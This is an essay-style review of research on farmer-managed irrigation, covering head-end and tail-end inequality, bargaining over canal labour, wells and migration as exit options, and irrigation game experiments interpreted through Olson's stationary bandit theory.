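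This bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Even if every canal missing from the database failed to serve its tail, about 700 canals would have to be missing, or nearly four for each one in the database, for the farmers' success rate to fall from 53 to 11 percent. Selection may well explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Selection bias may be a bigger problem for the evidence on headworks. Donors have reason to build permanent headworks where farmers struggle with temporary ones, for example on a river that floods or changes course. Such a canal might have delivered water poorly to its tail even before it had permanent headworks, and the new headworks would then wrongly appear to be the cause.

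Regmi's own study of 74 farmer-managed systems in Chitwan shows that a system's performance can depend on its river. The north-south rivers there come out of the hills on steep gradients, carry little water and flow seasonally, while the east-west rivers are gentler and run all year. All the canals on the east-west rivers could draw water for more than nine months of the year, but only one in four of those on the north-south rivers could. The canals on the east-west rivers also scored 1.25 times as high on agricultural productivity and 1.18 times as high on the state of their infrastructure. Farmers managed all 74 systems, so the type of management cannot explain these differences.

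Yet farmers on the difficult rivers followed their rules significantly better. This fits Ostrom's argument that farmers cooperate more when a canal needs more work. The argument has limits, though, because the canals that needed the most work did not have the best harvests. Hard conditions may lead farmers to cooperate more without making up for a poor river.

Size looks like less of a problem. Ambler's extra canals did not weaken the results, and Regmi found no correlation between a system's size and collective action in Chitwan, which matches Lam's finding. However, farmers cooperated less where incomes were more unequal. That could affect the national comparison if farmers on government canals, which often cover new and mixed settlements, had more unequal incomes to begin with. Controls for size and slope would not account for this.

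The coding may also be biased. Ostrom's team set out to learn why farmer-managed systems were more effective, so the coders presumably knew which answer would fit. Whether a tail gets "adequate" water is partly a judgment, which their expectations could have influenced. The field visits reduce this concern somewhat, because people who had walked the canal could check what others had coded from documents. But the same project did both the coding and the visits, and Ostrom does not say that the visitors worked without knowing the earlier answers.

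One chapter of Ratajczyk's doctoral dissertation, *From Design Principles to Principles of Design* (2018), tests how far separate coders agree when they read the same case studies of shared resources. Agreement varied between coding teams and between groups of questions. The coders agreed most about whether a resource and its users had clear boundaries, and least about how local groups fitted into larger organizations. Whether water reaches the last field is a more concrete question than either, so coders may agree on it fairly well. They probably agree less on questions about trust and rule-following.

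### An assistance project on nineteen canals

Following the same canals before and after a change removes some of these problems, because a canal's slope and size stay roughly the same. In *Analyzing the dynamic complexity of development interventions*, Lam and Ostrom (2010) examine a well-documented case, an assistance project that began in Nepal in the mid-1980s. They contrast it with the usual practice in Asia of hiring outside engineers to replace farmers' canals with modern ones.

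The project covered nineteen small farmer-managed systems in the Indrawati River Basin, in Sindhupalchok. Ratajczyk, who has studied the same nineteen canals over three decades, calls Sindhupalchok the poorest district in Nepal. The project team made an inventory of the area's canals before choosing where to work. Farmers took part in planning, design and construction, and learned from farmers on other canals through farmer-to-farmer training. The planners wanted to increase the food supply and strengthen the farmers' ability to govern themselves.

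Researchers returned in 1991 and 1999, which allowed Lam and Ostrom to distinguish quick gains from lasting ones. This matters for the bargaining account because new irrigation works bring more water at once, whereas a change in how much head-enders and tail-enders depend on each other may take years to affect the water supply at the tail. Lam and Ostrom looked for combinations of conditions under which canals kept their gains, rather than estimating the effect of each factor separately. These conditions included further spending on the works, formal rules, fines, steady leadership and joint maintenance by the farmers.

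Even this design falls short of an experiment. The team chose the nineteen canals and may have picked promising ones. All of them received help, so a rise in cropping intensity could also reflect new seeds, better roads or a run of wet years. The project also combined construction with training and participation, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. A stronger test would randomly assign some canals to receive permanent headworks and others to receive only farmer training, then measure the water at the last gate for several years in both groups.

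Having only nineteen canals also limits a search for combinations of conditions. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so at least 13 combinations would have no canal, and many of the others would have only one. Such an analysis can suggest that rules and leadership work together with construction, but one canal with a different result could change the pattern.

### Unequal access along the same canal

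Some users of a canal can do badly even when the canal does well on average, and their position along it is only one of the reasons. In *Inequality of access in irrigation systems of the Mid-Hills of Nepal*, Pariyar, Lovett and Snell analyze answers from 199 households on three canals. Farmers managed Phalebas, which was built in 1931 and had temporary headworks and a mostly unlined canal. The government managed Begnas and ran Rainastar jointly with the farmers, and both had permanent headworks.

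| Average per household | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households surveyed | 40 | 103 | 56 |
| Irrigated lowland (hectares) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Hours of irrigation, monsoon | 979 | 501 | 327 |
| Hours of irrigation, winter | 530 | 119 | 43 |
| Hours of irrigation, spring | 508 | 171 | 121 |
| Days of maintenance per hectare | 13.9 | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Share not paying the water fee | 42.5% | 22.3% | 30.4% |

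Over the year, head-end households irrigated for about four times as many hours as tail-end households, partly because they had more than twice as much irrigated lowland. Per hectare of lowland, they irrigated for a little under twice as many hours over the year, but more than five times as many in winter. Adjusting for land may understate the inequality, since tail-enders may have little irrigated land because water seldom reaches them. Hours also understate the difference in volume if the flow is weaker at the tail.

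The tail-enders got less water, although they did slightly more maintenance per hectare and were more likely than the head-enders to pay the fee. We would not expect this if farmers received water in return for their labor. However, two of the three canals had permanent headworks, where Ostrom would expect the tail-enders' work to gain them little. The published figures combine all three canals, so they cannot show whether the tail-enders at Phalebas got more water for their work. In interviews, head-end farmers said they should have priority rights to the water, which suggests that at least some of them did not think they owed the tail-enders a share.

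Farm size mattered as much as location. Pariyar, Lovett and Snell classed households as having strong or weak access to water, based on whether farmers found their supply adequate, reliable and fair. In their regression, being at the tail end of the canal multiplied the odds of strong access by 0.39 compared with being in the middle, and having a small farm multiplied them by 0.38 compared with having a medium one. If a medium-sized farm in the middle had a 50 percent chance of strong access, a similar farm at the tail would have about a 28 percent chance. Both results are only just statistically significant by the usual test, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

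The costs also fell more heavily on small farms. Households with large, medium and small holdings each spent about the same on maintenance and meetings, between 364 and 368 rupees a year. This came to about 350 rupees a hectare for the large farms and 2,100 for the small ones. Because households with more land benefited more from these canals, equal contributions were arguably unfair. Large landholders also spent nearly twice as many days in meetings of the water users' association, where they could influence the rules. At Begnas, local informants said that powerful farmers dominated the canal's management and used it for political gain.

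Caste affects access to water partly through land. Dalits, whom the Hindu caste system has historically placed at the bottom, held about half as much land as higher-caste households and often farmed poor plots at the tail. They did 24.6 days of maintenance per hectare, compared with 12.8 for the higher castes, but irrigated for a little over half as many hours. Households headed by women also did more maintenance per hectare and irrigated for fewer hours than those headed by men. Neither caste nor gender had a clear effect once the regression held farm size and location constant. They could still matter, because a Dalit family's small plot at the tail may itself be a result of caste. The sample also included only 27 Dalit households, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

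In the same regression, farmers on lined canals had much lower odds of strong access, the reverse of what Ostrom found. The more likely explanation is the small number of canals. There were only three, and Begnas, the one with cement lining, was also the one the government ran. The regression therefore can't show whether the lining, the managers or something else about Begnas lowered the odds. Ostrom's much larger set is better evidence on lining.

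More recent research has focused on who helps run the canals as men leave to work elsewhere. In a 2019 phone survey by Meinzen-Dick, Pradhan and Zhang, between 96 and 99 percent of the association leaders who answered were men, depending on the region. Associations had changed their rules to let more women take part, but the researchers remain concerned about how much work falls on women. They caution that many of the interviewers worked for the government's irrigation department and that leaders may have overstated women's participation. They asked about labor shortages, deteriorating canals and idle land, but did not measure how water was divided between head and tail, so the survey cannot show whether the gap in the older database has narrowed.

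## When farmers can leave: wells, wage work and the loss of mutual need

The bargain over labor and water depends on what each side could get without the other. Farmers can improve their side of it by sinking a private well or finding wage work in town. Both are exit options, alternatives that make a user less dependent on the canal. An exit option strengthens a farmer's position even if he stays in the village and keeps irrigating, because he could manage without his neighbors.

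### Who gains from a well or a job in town

The first row of the table below repeats the labor bargain on the invented canal. Suppose one or both sides now have wells. After pumping costs, a side's wells are worth 25 a year to it if the two sides do not maintain the canal together, but only 5 if the canal runs well, because the owners then pump only in dry spells.

The last row of the table shows a case with no wells, in which jobs in town double the value of a day's labor. Joint upkeep then costs 40 instead of 20. If the head-enders work on their own, their harvest is worth 40 and the labor for it costs 20 instead of 10.

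| Invented example | Total if both sides work | Head-enders on their own | Tail-enders on their own | Gain from working together | Head-enders' payoff | Tail-enders' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit option | 80 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| Tail-enders have wells | 85 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Head-enders have wells | 85 | 55 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| Both have wells | 90 | 55 | 25 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
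| Wages in town double | 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Whoever owns the wells gains bargaining power. If the tail-enders own them, the head-enders have to leave them enough canal water to grow crops worth 50 instead of 40, even though the tail-enders now need that water less. If the head-enders own them, the tail-enders lose 10, as they did when a donor built permanent headworks.

In every row, maintaining the canal together still yields more than working apart. But when both sides have wells the gain is only 10, which may not cover the trouble of holding meetings and catching thieves. If better pumps made each side's wells worth 35 without the canal, the two sides would get 100 apart and 90 together, and neither would have a reason to clear the silt for the other.

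Wage work has a less one-sided effect, making the canal worth less to both head-enders and tail-enders. The payoffs in the last row leave out earnings in town, so the farmers may still be richer overall. If a day's labor became five times as valuable, the labor needed for upkeep would be worth as much as the whole harvest, and nobody would do it. Below that level, wages can help the tail-enders bargain. A family with a son who sends money home can afford to lose a harvest, so the head-enders have more reason to take its threat to strike seriously.

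### Why a few departures can hurt those who stay

The table treats the tail-enders as one party, but households usually leave one at a time. Suppose ten tail-end households each grow crops worth 4 with canal water and do 1.5 of labor, for a net gain of 2.5. Four of them dig wells and stop coming to work. There is as much silt to clear as before, so the other six have to do 2.5 each, and their net gain falls to 1.5. If only three remain, each would have to do 5 of labor for crops worth 4, so they stop working on the canal too. They lose its water even though each of them would have kept doing the old share of the work.

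The households that leave also stop using canal water, which could make up for the extra work. Six households sharing the water of ten would be better off if they had enough land to use it. But the head-enders can take that water first.

### Wells and tanks in Tamil Nadu

The most direct evidence on wells comes from the irrigation tanks of Tamil Nadu, in southern India. A tank is a reservoir behind an earthen bank that collects rainwater and releases it through sluices to the fields below. Farmers have to keep silt out of the tank and its channels, and the fields nearest the tank get water most easily, so tanks have much the same problems as canals.

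In *Effects on poverty and equity of the decline in collective tank irrigation*, Kajisa, Palanisami and Sakurai (2007) analyzed village and household data from 1999 on tanks that informal farmers' organizations managed for growing rice. They found that the spread of private wells was one major reason collective management declined. Their analysis predicts that when it declines, only farmers who rely solely on the tank lose rice yields. These farmers' income and consumption also fall, because they cannot earn enough from farm labor or other work to make up for the lost rice. Well owners are largely protected from the tank's decay, so they have little reason to prevent it.

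Balasubramanian and Selvaraj (2003), in *Poverty, Private Property and Common Pool Resource Management*, surveyed 300 respondents in 30 Tamil Nadu villages in 2001 and 2002. Villagers took much less part in managing the tank where there were more private wells, and poor households, who depended on the tank more, contributed more than others. A few wells eased the tank's decline, but a continued increase made it worse. The example of the ten households suggests a possible reason, which is that the first to leave may free water worth more than the labor they withdraw, but the survey does not establish this.

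In *Designing Collective Action*, Lindberg, Rajagopal and colleagues studied six villages in the Tiruchirapalli area of Tamil Nadu in 1980 and again in 2005, when they sampled 213 farming households. In the three villages that relied on tanks and wells, the number of wells rose from 750 to 1,477, while the tanks' share of the irrigated area fell from 19 to 5 percent. At one silted-up tank, a man waded in to show that the water reached only his navel, where he once could not touch the bottom. Villagers said they could agree on nothing except the yearly temple festival. Yet the rice below the tank was deep green, and there were pump houses across the fields. Three years of drought preceded the second visit, so the weather accounts for some of the fall in tank irrigation.

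The other three villages used canals, and the farmers who organized repairs there were mostly tail-enders. In one association, about 30 of 300 farmers had joined, and respondents said head-enders showed little interest because they got water anyway. In Ostrom's account of Nepal, head-enders needed the tail-enders' labor, which would lead us to expect more interest from head-enders here. But another of the Tiruchi associations paid a contractor to clear the silt, using the income from a bank deposit funded mostly by a government grant. When outside money pays for upkeep, head-enders don't need the tail-enders' labor, so tail-enders can't put pressure on them by withholding it.

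### When wells relieve the tail

A tail-ender can also use a well to recover water that seeps out of the canal. In the earlier seepage example, only 66 of every 100 units reached the fifth farm. If the fifth farmer could pump up half of the missing 34, he would have 83, though he would have to pay for the pumping. Concrete lining, which seems to have helped tail-enders in Nepal, would keep much of this water from seeping into the ground.

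Farmers in Tamil Nadu have long combined wells with tanks in this way. Groundwater moves slowly and hardly evaporates, so a well can still supply water after the tank is empty. In the Tiruchi canal villages, the number of wells rose from 146 to 467 as the river became less reliable, and farmers without wells could buy water from those who had them. Lindberg and colleagues think the move from canals to wells made good sense for the water economy as a whole, since canals lose so much water on the way.

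They also describe two ways tail-enders can lose out. Pumping upstream takes water that would have flowed downstream, so being upstream is an advantage with groundwater too. Farmers with money can deepen their wells and buy stronger pumps, which draw water away from their neighbors' wells, while tenants have little incentive to invest in land they don't own. Modak, in *From Public to Private Irrigation*, finds a similar pattern across India, where the shift to private groundwater irrigation has accompanied greater inequality in who owns equipment and has an assured supply. Wells therefore mainly help the tail-enders who can afford them.

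Well owners in Tiruchi ignored the fact that their wells depended in the long run on water from the canals and tanks. Overlooking this can make leaving the shared canal look better than it is. In the invented example, two sides whose wells were worth 35 each would do better to abandon the joint canal. If the wells then ran low and were worth only 10 each, the head-enders would get 40 and the tail-enders 10, a total of 50 compared with the 90 they had together. By then the canal might need years of neglected work before it could run properly again.

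### Jobs, roads and migration

Exit through wage work is harder to measure, so researchers often use signs that jobs are within reach. Bardhan (2000) studied 48 irrigation communities in Tamil Nadu, half on canals and half on tanks, averaging 53 households each, in *Irrigation and Cooperation*. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that communities with better links to towns, for example by bus or telephone, maintained their channels worse, broke the water rules more often and had more conflicts over water. There is also weak evidence in the survey that farmers with another source of irrigation broke the rules more.

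A bus service is a rough measure of how easily farmers can leave, because it also brings traders, officials and new crops. It doesn't show whether head-enders or tail-enders had the better jobs. The ability to leave was also only one of several influences on cooperation. *Water Community* (2000), which draws on a survey in the same state, finds more cooperation in small groups, in communities with guards, and where farmers share costs in proportion.

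In the Philippines, Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi's *The Conditions of Collective Action for Local Commons Management* studied irrigators' associations on 46 systems that the government had recently handed over to their users. It scored each system on whether it had maintenance rules, coordinated rice planting, organized monitoring and had users take water in turns. Systems with a higher ratio of non-farm to farm households scored worse, and were less likely to have organized monitoring or turn-taking. Monitoring and turn-taking protect tail-enders from their upstream neighbors, so tail-enders probably bear much of the harm when these are missing.

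Fujita and colleagues also found that farmers had more trouble organizing where water was abundant everywhere, and where supply differed greatly between the upper and lower reaches. The first result fits the idea that farmers cooperate when they need each other. The second also fits the bargaining account, since head-enders with plenty of water have less to gain from a deal.

China has had far more migration, with at least 280 million people moving from the countryside to cities over four decades. Wang, Chen and Araral (2016), in *The Effects of Migration on Collective Action in the Commons*, surveyed 1,780 households in 18 provinces and found that migration significantly reduced collective irrigation, after controlling for many other influences. To examine how this happens, Wang, Su and Araral (2022), in *Migration and collective action in the commons*, used data on 1,985 households in 20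 provinces to estimate how much migration changed certain features of village life and how much those features in turn affected irrigation.

Reduced dependence on farming and weaker leadership together accounted for about two thirds of the effect. Weaker social capital (trust, networks and reciprocity) and a weaker sense of community also contributed. The bargaining account predicts the role of dependence but not that of leadership. In some Henan villages, the people with a talent for organizing had gone to the cities, leaving mostly children and the elderly. Even farmers who still need each other may therefore have nobody to call a meeting to bargain.

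The evidence from Nepal is thinner, but farmers there have turned to cash and machines, which suggests that upkeep can continue after workers leave, as long as migrants' families have money and the association can collect it.

Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson note that if the people who leave are the ones who care least about the canal's future, those who stay may conserve it better. But a village has fewer ways to punish people who can easily go elsewhere. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson cite Baker's study of 39 kuhls, traditional canal systems in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. Baker argued that jobs outside farming put the most strain on kuhls that crossed village boundaries, mixed several castes and had unequal landholdings. Where farmers were more alike and relied heavily on the water, their arrangements could withstand the new jobs.

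### Does exit cause the decline, or follow from it?

Farmers may also dig wells and take jobs because cooperation has already failed. Suresh Kumar and Palanisami (2020), in *Why should farmers invest in wells when irrigation tanks underperform*, found that Tamil Nadu farmers respond to poor tanks by adding wells, and that those who do not invest forgo income. Balasubramanian and Selvaraj also describe wells and migration as ways of coping with the collapse of the old tank institutions. In the Tiruchi canal villages, farmers dug wells to make up for a shortage of river water that came from a dispute with the upstream state of Karnataka and had little to do with their neighbors' laziness.

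The timing in China raises a similar doubt. The country had 138,300 wells in 1964 and 2.7 million by 1980, more than half of the 5.08 million it had in 2011. Much of the move to wells therefore came before most of the migration, and the 2016 paper's suggestion that migration added to it is presented only as speculation. From 2003 the government also no longer required villagers to work on irrigation projects, which by itself would have reduced collective upkeep.

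The Tamil Nadu surveys mostly compare villages at one date, so they cannot easily show whether irrigation declined before or after farmers began to leave. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with an instrumental variable, something that affects migration but has no other influence on irrigation. This isolates the part of migration that poor irrigation did not cause, but only if the variable truly has no other influence, which data can rarely prove.

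Soil can also help separate cause from effect, because failed cooperation does not change a village's soil. The president of one Tiruchi association told Lindberg and colleagues that thick clay made wells hard to bore, so farmers there still depended on the canal. This is weak evidence by itself, because the association may have depended more on him than on the clay. He was a big landlord who had paid 90 percent of the members' contributions and held much of the land the canals served. But Lindberg and colleagues also cite David Mosse's comparison of villages in the old Ramnad district, where tanks had fallen into disrepair in one type of village and communal upkeep survived in another. The difference was related to how easily farmers could manage on their own with the soil they had. Soil also affects crops and tanks in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

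The newest evidence concerns whether tanks perform worse when people stop taking part. Sathiyamoorthy, Kajisa and Sakurai (2023), in *Performance of community-based tank irrigation system and its determinants*, used satellite images from two periods to measure the performance of tanks in 100 Tamil Nadu villages, rather than relying on villagers' opinions of their own tank. Community participation significantly improved the tanks' performance.

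Together, these studies make a vicious circle more likely than a single cause. A bad canal gives farmers a reason to dig wells, and farmers with wells have less reason to repair the canal. If so, repairing a tank once would not be enough, because well owners would still have little reason to maintain it. Lindberg and colleagues suggest that the law should require farmers to join the local water users' association before they can use any water. Well owners would then have to help look after the canals and tanks that refill their wells. Enforcement would be difficult, since Tamil Nadu passed a groundwater act in 2003 and, by their account, did nothing to implement it.

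## Experiments: how much upstream players take, and how downstream players answer

Field studies have trouble separating the effect of a farmer's position along the canal from the effects of other factors. Farmers at the head may also own more land, and a well may be a cause or a result of the canal's decline. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning people places along an imaginary canal and paying them according to how well they do. Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues did this with villagers and students in Colombia and Thailand in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (2012). Their upstream players took more than an equal share of the water but left enough to keep the others working on the canal. The researchers called them "stationary bandits", a term from Olson's theory of dictatorship.

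### Why a thief might settle down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asks why most subjects of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang in 1920s China apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed, even though he taxed them heavily. He argues that a roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so people in his path have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he collects more in the long run if he leaves them enough to keep producing.

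The ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose a village would produce 80 if he took a quarter of the output, 60 if he took half and 20 if he took three quarters. He would collect 20, 30 or 15, so he takes half. He would also pay for works that raise output, but only while each extra coin he spends adds at least two coins to output, because he gets only half of the gain.

A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to stay in power. An ox worth 30 might bring in taxes of 10 a year. He gains more by leaving it alone if he expects to rule for ten years, but more by seizing it if he expects to rule for only two. A ruler with no reason to care about the future acts like a roving bandit. His subjects can never be sure he won't become one, since no court can hold an autocrat to his promises.

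A head-ender who needs the tail-enders' labor is in a similar position to Olson's ruler, and may leave water in the canal even without kindness or a formal deal. But unlike the ruler, who has an army, a head-ender cannot force anybody to clear silt.

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts Olson's theory even for dictators. He objects that much of it treats the stationary bandit roughly as a profit-maximizing firm, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. An irrigation game can test whether people in a privileged position calculate the way Olson's bandit does.

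### The game

In the game that Janssen and colleagues designed, five people drew lots for positions A to E, with A nearest the source, and kept them for ten rounds. In each round every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to invest in the canal. The group's total investment determined how much water the canal carried. A then took as much of it as A liked, B took from what was left, and so on down to E. A unit of water was worth the same as a token that a player kept, so player $i$ earned

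$$z_i = 10 - x_i + y_i$$

in each round, where $x_i$ is the investment and $y_i$ is the water taken. The first two columns below give the water table. The last column adds the tokens the group keeps, assuming it invests the smallest amount in each range.

| Tokens the group invests | Units of water | Group's total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0 | 50 |
| 11–15 | 5 | 44 |
| 16–20 | 20 | 54 |
| 21–25 | 40 | 69 |
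| 26–30 | 60 | 84 |
| 31–35 | 75 | 94 |
| 36–40 | 85 | 99 |
| 41–45 | 95 | 104 |
| 46–50 | 100 | 104 |

If all five players cared only about their own earnings and expected the same of each other, nobody would invest. In the last round, A would take any water produced. Expecting this, the other four would keep their tokens, and A would too, because 10 tokens alone produce no water. Since nobody would invest in the last round whatever happened earlier, the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Everyone would keep their 10 tokens, and the group would earn 50. A group that cooperated fully would earn 104, either by investing 41 tokens for 95 units of water and keeping 9, or by investing 46 for 100 units and keeping 4.

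The table also determines whose labor A needs. A and B could invest all 20 of their tokens and get back 20 units of water, which gains them nothing. If C joined them, the three could invest 26 tokens, take 60 units and keep 4 tokens, for a total of 64 instead of the 30 they started with. With D as well, the four could earn 89. With E, the group could earn 104, only 5 more than the 99 it would have if E kept all 10 tokens. So if the other four cooperate, E has little leverage. D and E have more together, since the group would lose 20 if both of them refused to invest.

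Players knew who else was in their group, but not how much each had invested, and they could not talk during the game. They learned how much water the canal carried and how much was left when their turn came, so they could work out what the people upstream had taken.

The researchers ran the game with 160 people in 32 groups. In each country, four groups played in a fishing village, four in a forest village and four in an irrigation village. The researchers later added four groups of students in Bogotá and four in Bangkok. A session lasted about three hours and typically paid one or two days' wages.

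### Equal work and unequal water

In the first ten rounds, players earned an average of 14.40 each per round, or 72 per group. This is about two fifths of the way from 50, what a group earns if nobody cooperates, to the maximum of 104. Players at all five positions invested similar amounts, but A and B took significantly more water than D and E. On average, the player at E invested more than they got back, so they would have earned more by keeping all 10 tokens.

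The players at the tail may have kept investing for several reasons. In the first round, people who expressed more trust in their community in a survey invested more, whatever their position. Janssen and colleagues suggest that some players felt a duty to contribute, which the instructions may have encouraged by referring to water. Players may also have responded to the steep part of the water table, where going from 21 to 26 tokens produces 20 more units of water. That gain is a good reason for the group to invest but a poor one for E, who seldom gets much of the extra water.

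The players did respond to how much A took. The group invested an average of 22.55 tokens in the round after A took a fifth of the water or less, and 17.71 in the round after A took half or more. Janssen and colleagues interpret the difference as retaliation.

Part of it probably has another cause. Players took larger shares when there was less water, so a group that invested little for any reason would also tend to have an A who looked greedy. The comparison covers 106 rounds of the first kind and 76 of the second, but many of these rounds come from the same groups, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In a regression that held the previous round's investment constant, unequal taking had no clear effect on the next round's investment during rounds 2 to 10, though it had a strong one in the second half of the game. The figures for individual players are even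 weaker evidence of retaliation by the tail, since they show almost no relation between what a player at E had gotten back from the canal and what that player invested next.

The evidence for a vicious circle is stronger when the researchers use all the rounds. Groups that invested less shared their water more unequally, and groups that shared unequally later invested less. The groups that got the most water generally also shared it more equally.

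### Did restraint pay?

If A were a stationary bandit in Olson's sense, A would hold back only as far as that was profitable. The published averages allow a rough check. According to the water table, 22.55 tokens bring 40 units of water and 17.71 bring 20. A fifth of 40 is 8 units and half of 20 is 10, so A did slightly better by taking half. Raising A's share from 20 to 50 percent gives A more water as long as the total falls by less than 60 percent, and here it fell by 50 percent.

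This calculation covers only one round ahead. If A took half the water every time and the others kept cutting back, the group's investment could fall below 16 tokens, where the canal carries only 5 units, or below 11, where it carries none. Averages also don't show that a small cut in investment can either move a group down a step in the table or leave its water supply unchanged. Still, the fall in investment alone does not look large enough to explain why A so often took no more than a fifth.

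Behavior at the other end of the canal suggests a different motive. Nobody came after E, so E had nothing to gain by leaving water. Student players at E took all of it. Villagers at E took only 73 percent of what reached them in the first ten rounds, even though they were already losing money on their investment. In later interviews, some said that one should not take all the remaining water because there are always people downstream, or that the trees and birds might need the last drops. Some of them may have wanted to please the experimenters, but they gave up real money, which no theory of banditry explains. Villagers at A and B also took smaller shares than the students did, perhaps partly because they too felt it was proper to hold back.

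Players also tended to copy those upstream, leaving more water if those players had left a large share and taking more if they had taken a lot. Trust raised investment at the start, but players at A who trusted their community more also took a larger share of the water. Janssen and colleagues suggest that these players trusted the others not to retaliate.

### Choosing the rule

After ten rounds, each group voted on a new rule for the next ten. All three options were meant to even out the water:

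- Under rotation, players would take the first turn one after another, so that each of them came first twice in ten rounds.
- Under a quota, each player had a right to 20 percent of the water. The experimenters threw a die each round, and on a six an inspector checked everyone. Players who had taken too much gave back the excess and paid a fine of 6 units.
- Under random order, the experimenters drew the order of taking afresh in every round, after the players had invested.

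Of the 32 groups, 22 chose rotation, 7 the quota and 3 random order. Average earnings then fell from 14.40 to 13.32 a round, mainly in the groups that had chosen rotation. But earnings became fairer, since the players who had started at D and E earned more than before.

Under rotation, the order of turns was ABCDE, then BCDEA, then CDEAB and so on, so whoever took first in one round took last in the next. The first player had little reason to leave water for the others, because any goodwill this created would mostly benefit somebody else. Olson's argument about short-lived rulers applies almost exactly. Players in first position took most of the water. They also invested more than the others, because they could count on getting the water their tokens produced, while players near the end of the line invested very little.

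Suppose a group has invested 21 tokens and somebody considers adding 5 more, which would raise the water from 40 units to 60. A player who expects to take half of the water gains 10 units for those 5 tokens, and one who expects a twentieth gains 1. E's return was just as low in the first ten rounds, when E invested anyway. Rotation may have made the difference, because a player who is always last gets water only if the canal runs well in every round, while one who will soon be first can save their effort for that round. Janssen and colleagues also think that players at the back were retaliating against the front player for taking so much. Only one player is in front at a time, so that player's extra investment could not make up for the cuts by those behind.

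With random order, players could not time their investment this way, and investment stayed about as high and as even as before. Only three groups chose this rule, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the harm came from players knowing their place in line before they decided how much to work. A real rotation might not cause the same harm, because farmers who clean a canal once, before a season in which everyone gets several turns, cannot match their labor to their turn.

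A player who took $e$ units more than the quota allowed kept them five times out of six and lost 6 units the other time, for an expected gain of $5e/6 - 1$. Cheating was therefore profitable on average for any excess above 1.2 units. Yet groups reacted most strongly to a greedy A under the quota. When A took a fifth or less, the group invested 26.9 tokens in the next round, and when A took half or more, it invested 14.8. On the water table, those investments correspond to 60 and 5 units. A fifth of 60 is 12 and half of 5 is 2.5, so A clearly gained from restraint here. Perhaps an agreed share told everyone exactly when A had cheated, and made them angrier. However, A took half or more in only ten rounds under the quota, and those came from at most seven groups.

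No group played rounds 11 to 20 under the old rules, so some of the fall in earnings could come from boredom or fading goodwill. The groups also picked their own rules, and those that preferred rotation may already have differed from the others. A cleaner test would assign the new rules at random and keep some groups on the old ones.

### From villages to an Arizona laboratory

In *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011) compared the Thai village games with experiments on undergraduates at Arizona State University, who also had to invest in a canal before they could take water from it. In both settings, head-enders took unequal shares, and downstream players revolted if the head-enders' share was very large. The researchers conclude that, across different social and ecological settings, a group succeeds only if its head-enders restrain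 themselves.

In 2025 Field and colleagues collected new data on a claim from *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, which describes a separate Arizona laboratory game of the same type. They reported that the claim replicated, with stronger results than the original. Nobody appears to have repeated the village game with new villagers.

The closest experiment is a laboratory version with the same water table, reported in *Irrigation experiments in the lab* (Baggio, Rollins and colleagues, 2015). In it, 16 groups of Arizona students played 15 rounds and invested an average of 5.87 of their 10 tokens. That is close to the average of about 5.8 in Thailand in the 2012 study, and above the average of about 4.0 in Colombia. The comparison with the villages is rough because rainfall varied in most rounds of the lab experiment. Baggio and colleagues found that upstream players'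 behavior was by far the most important influence on how well the group cooperated.

Position affected investment in some versions of the game. In a two-player version by Pérez, Baggio and colleagues (2012), the player with first access to the water invested more. With only one partner downstream, the upstream player may have felt more responsible for whether there was any water at all. In the villages, A and E invested about the same amount on average, but A invested more once the researchers accounted for what each had received in the previous round.

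### Where the restraint might come from

Selfish players would never start the canal, so some researchers have used computer models to look for better descriptions of the people in these games. Janssen (2012), in *Irrigation game*, reports that traditional models of decision-making cannot explain the data from the 32 groups. He built a model in which simulated players sometimes make mistakes, care about what others earn and learn from experience. Later work has not settled which of these matters most. Janssen and Baggio (2017), in *Using Agent-Based Models to Compare Behavioral Theories on Experimental Data*, tested several theories, from pure selfishness to pure altruism, on data from 44 groups and found that none clearly fit best. Miranda, Garibay and Baggio (2023), in *Evolutionary Model Discovery of Human Behavioral Factors Driving Decision-Making in Irrigation Experiments*, used a program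 to search many possible rules for how much a player invests. The rules that fit best usually included concern for others and players' sense of how their income compared with other people's, along with more randomness than earlier models had. The concern for others is at odds with a pure bandit theory, under which players at the head would care about the others' income only as far as it affected their own.

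In *Evolution of cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, Janssen and Rollins (2012) studied how people came to behave like this when a selfish head-ender seems to do better than a generous one. They simulated groups whose habits spread by cultural group selection, in which the ways of successful groups become more common. The simulations produced the pattern from the villages, in which groups that cooperate well also share more equally, when the players also regularly took part in easier games where everybody had the same position and contributed to a shared benefit.

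The result may mean that villagers learn to cooperate in activities where nobody is upstream, such as building a road or holding a festival, and bring the habit to the canal. If so, a canal whose users share nothing else would be harder to govern. But in the Tamil Nadu villages where farmers could agree only on the temple festival, the festival had not saved the irrigation tank. Janssen and Rollins's model shows that a history of cooperating on other things could produce restraint, but it can't show that it did. In another version of *Evolution of Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, they called the results preliminary and made the stronger claim that cooperation can evolve only if players also play games in which nobody is upstream. The published abstract leaves out "only", and the weaker claim is easier to defend, because a model can rule out only the explanations it includes.

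### From the game to a canal

One or two days' wages is good pay for an afternoon, but it is small compared with a harvest. Head-enders who could lose a crop in a dry year may be less generous than players who could lose only a few tokens. Tail-enders may be less willing to punish them, because a hungry family cannot easily go on strike. The game also made greed more rewarding than it often is on a farm. Each additional unit of water was worth as much to A as the first, whereas a farmer's crops can use only so much.

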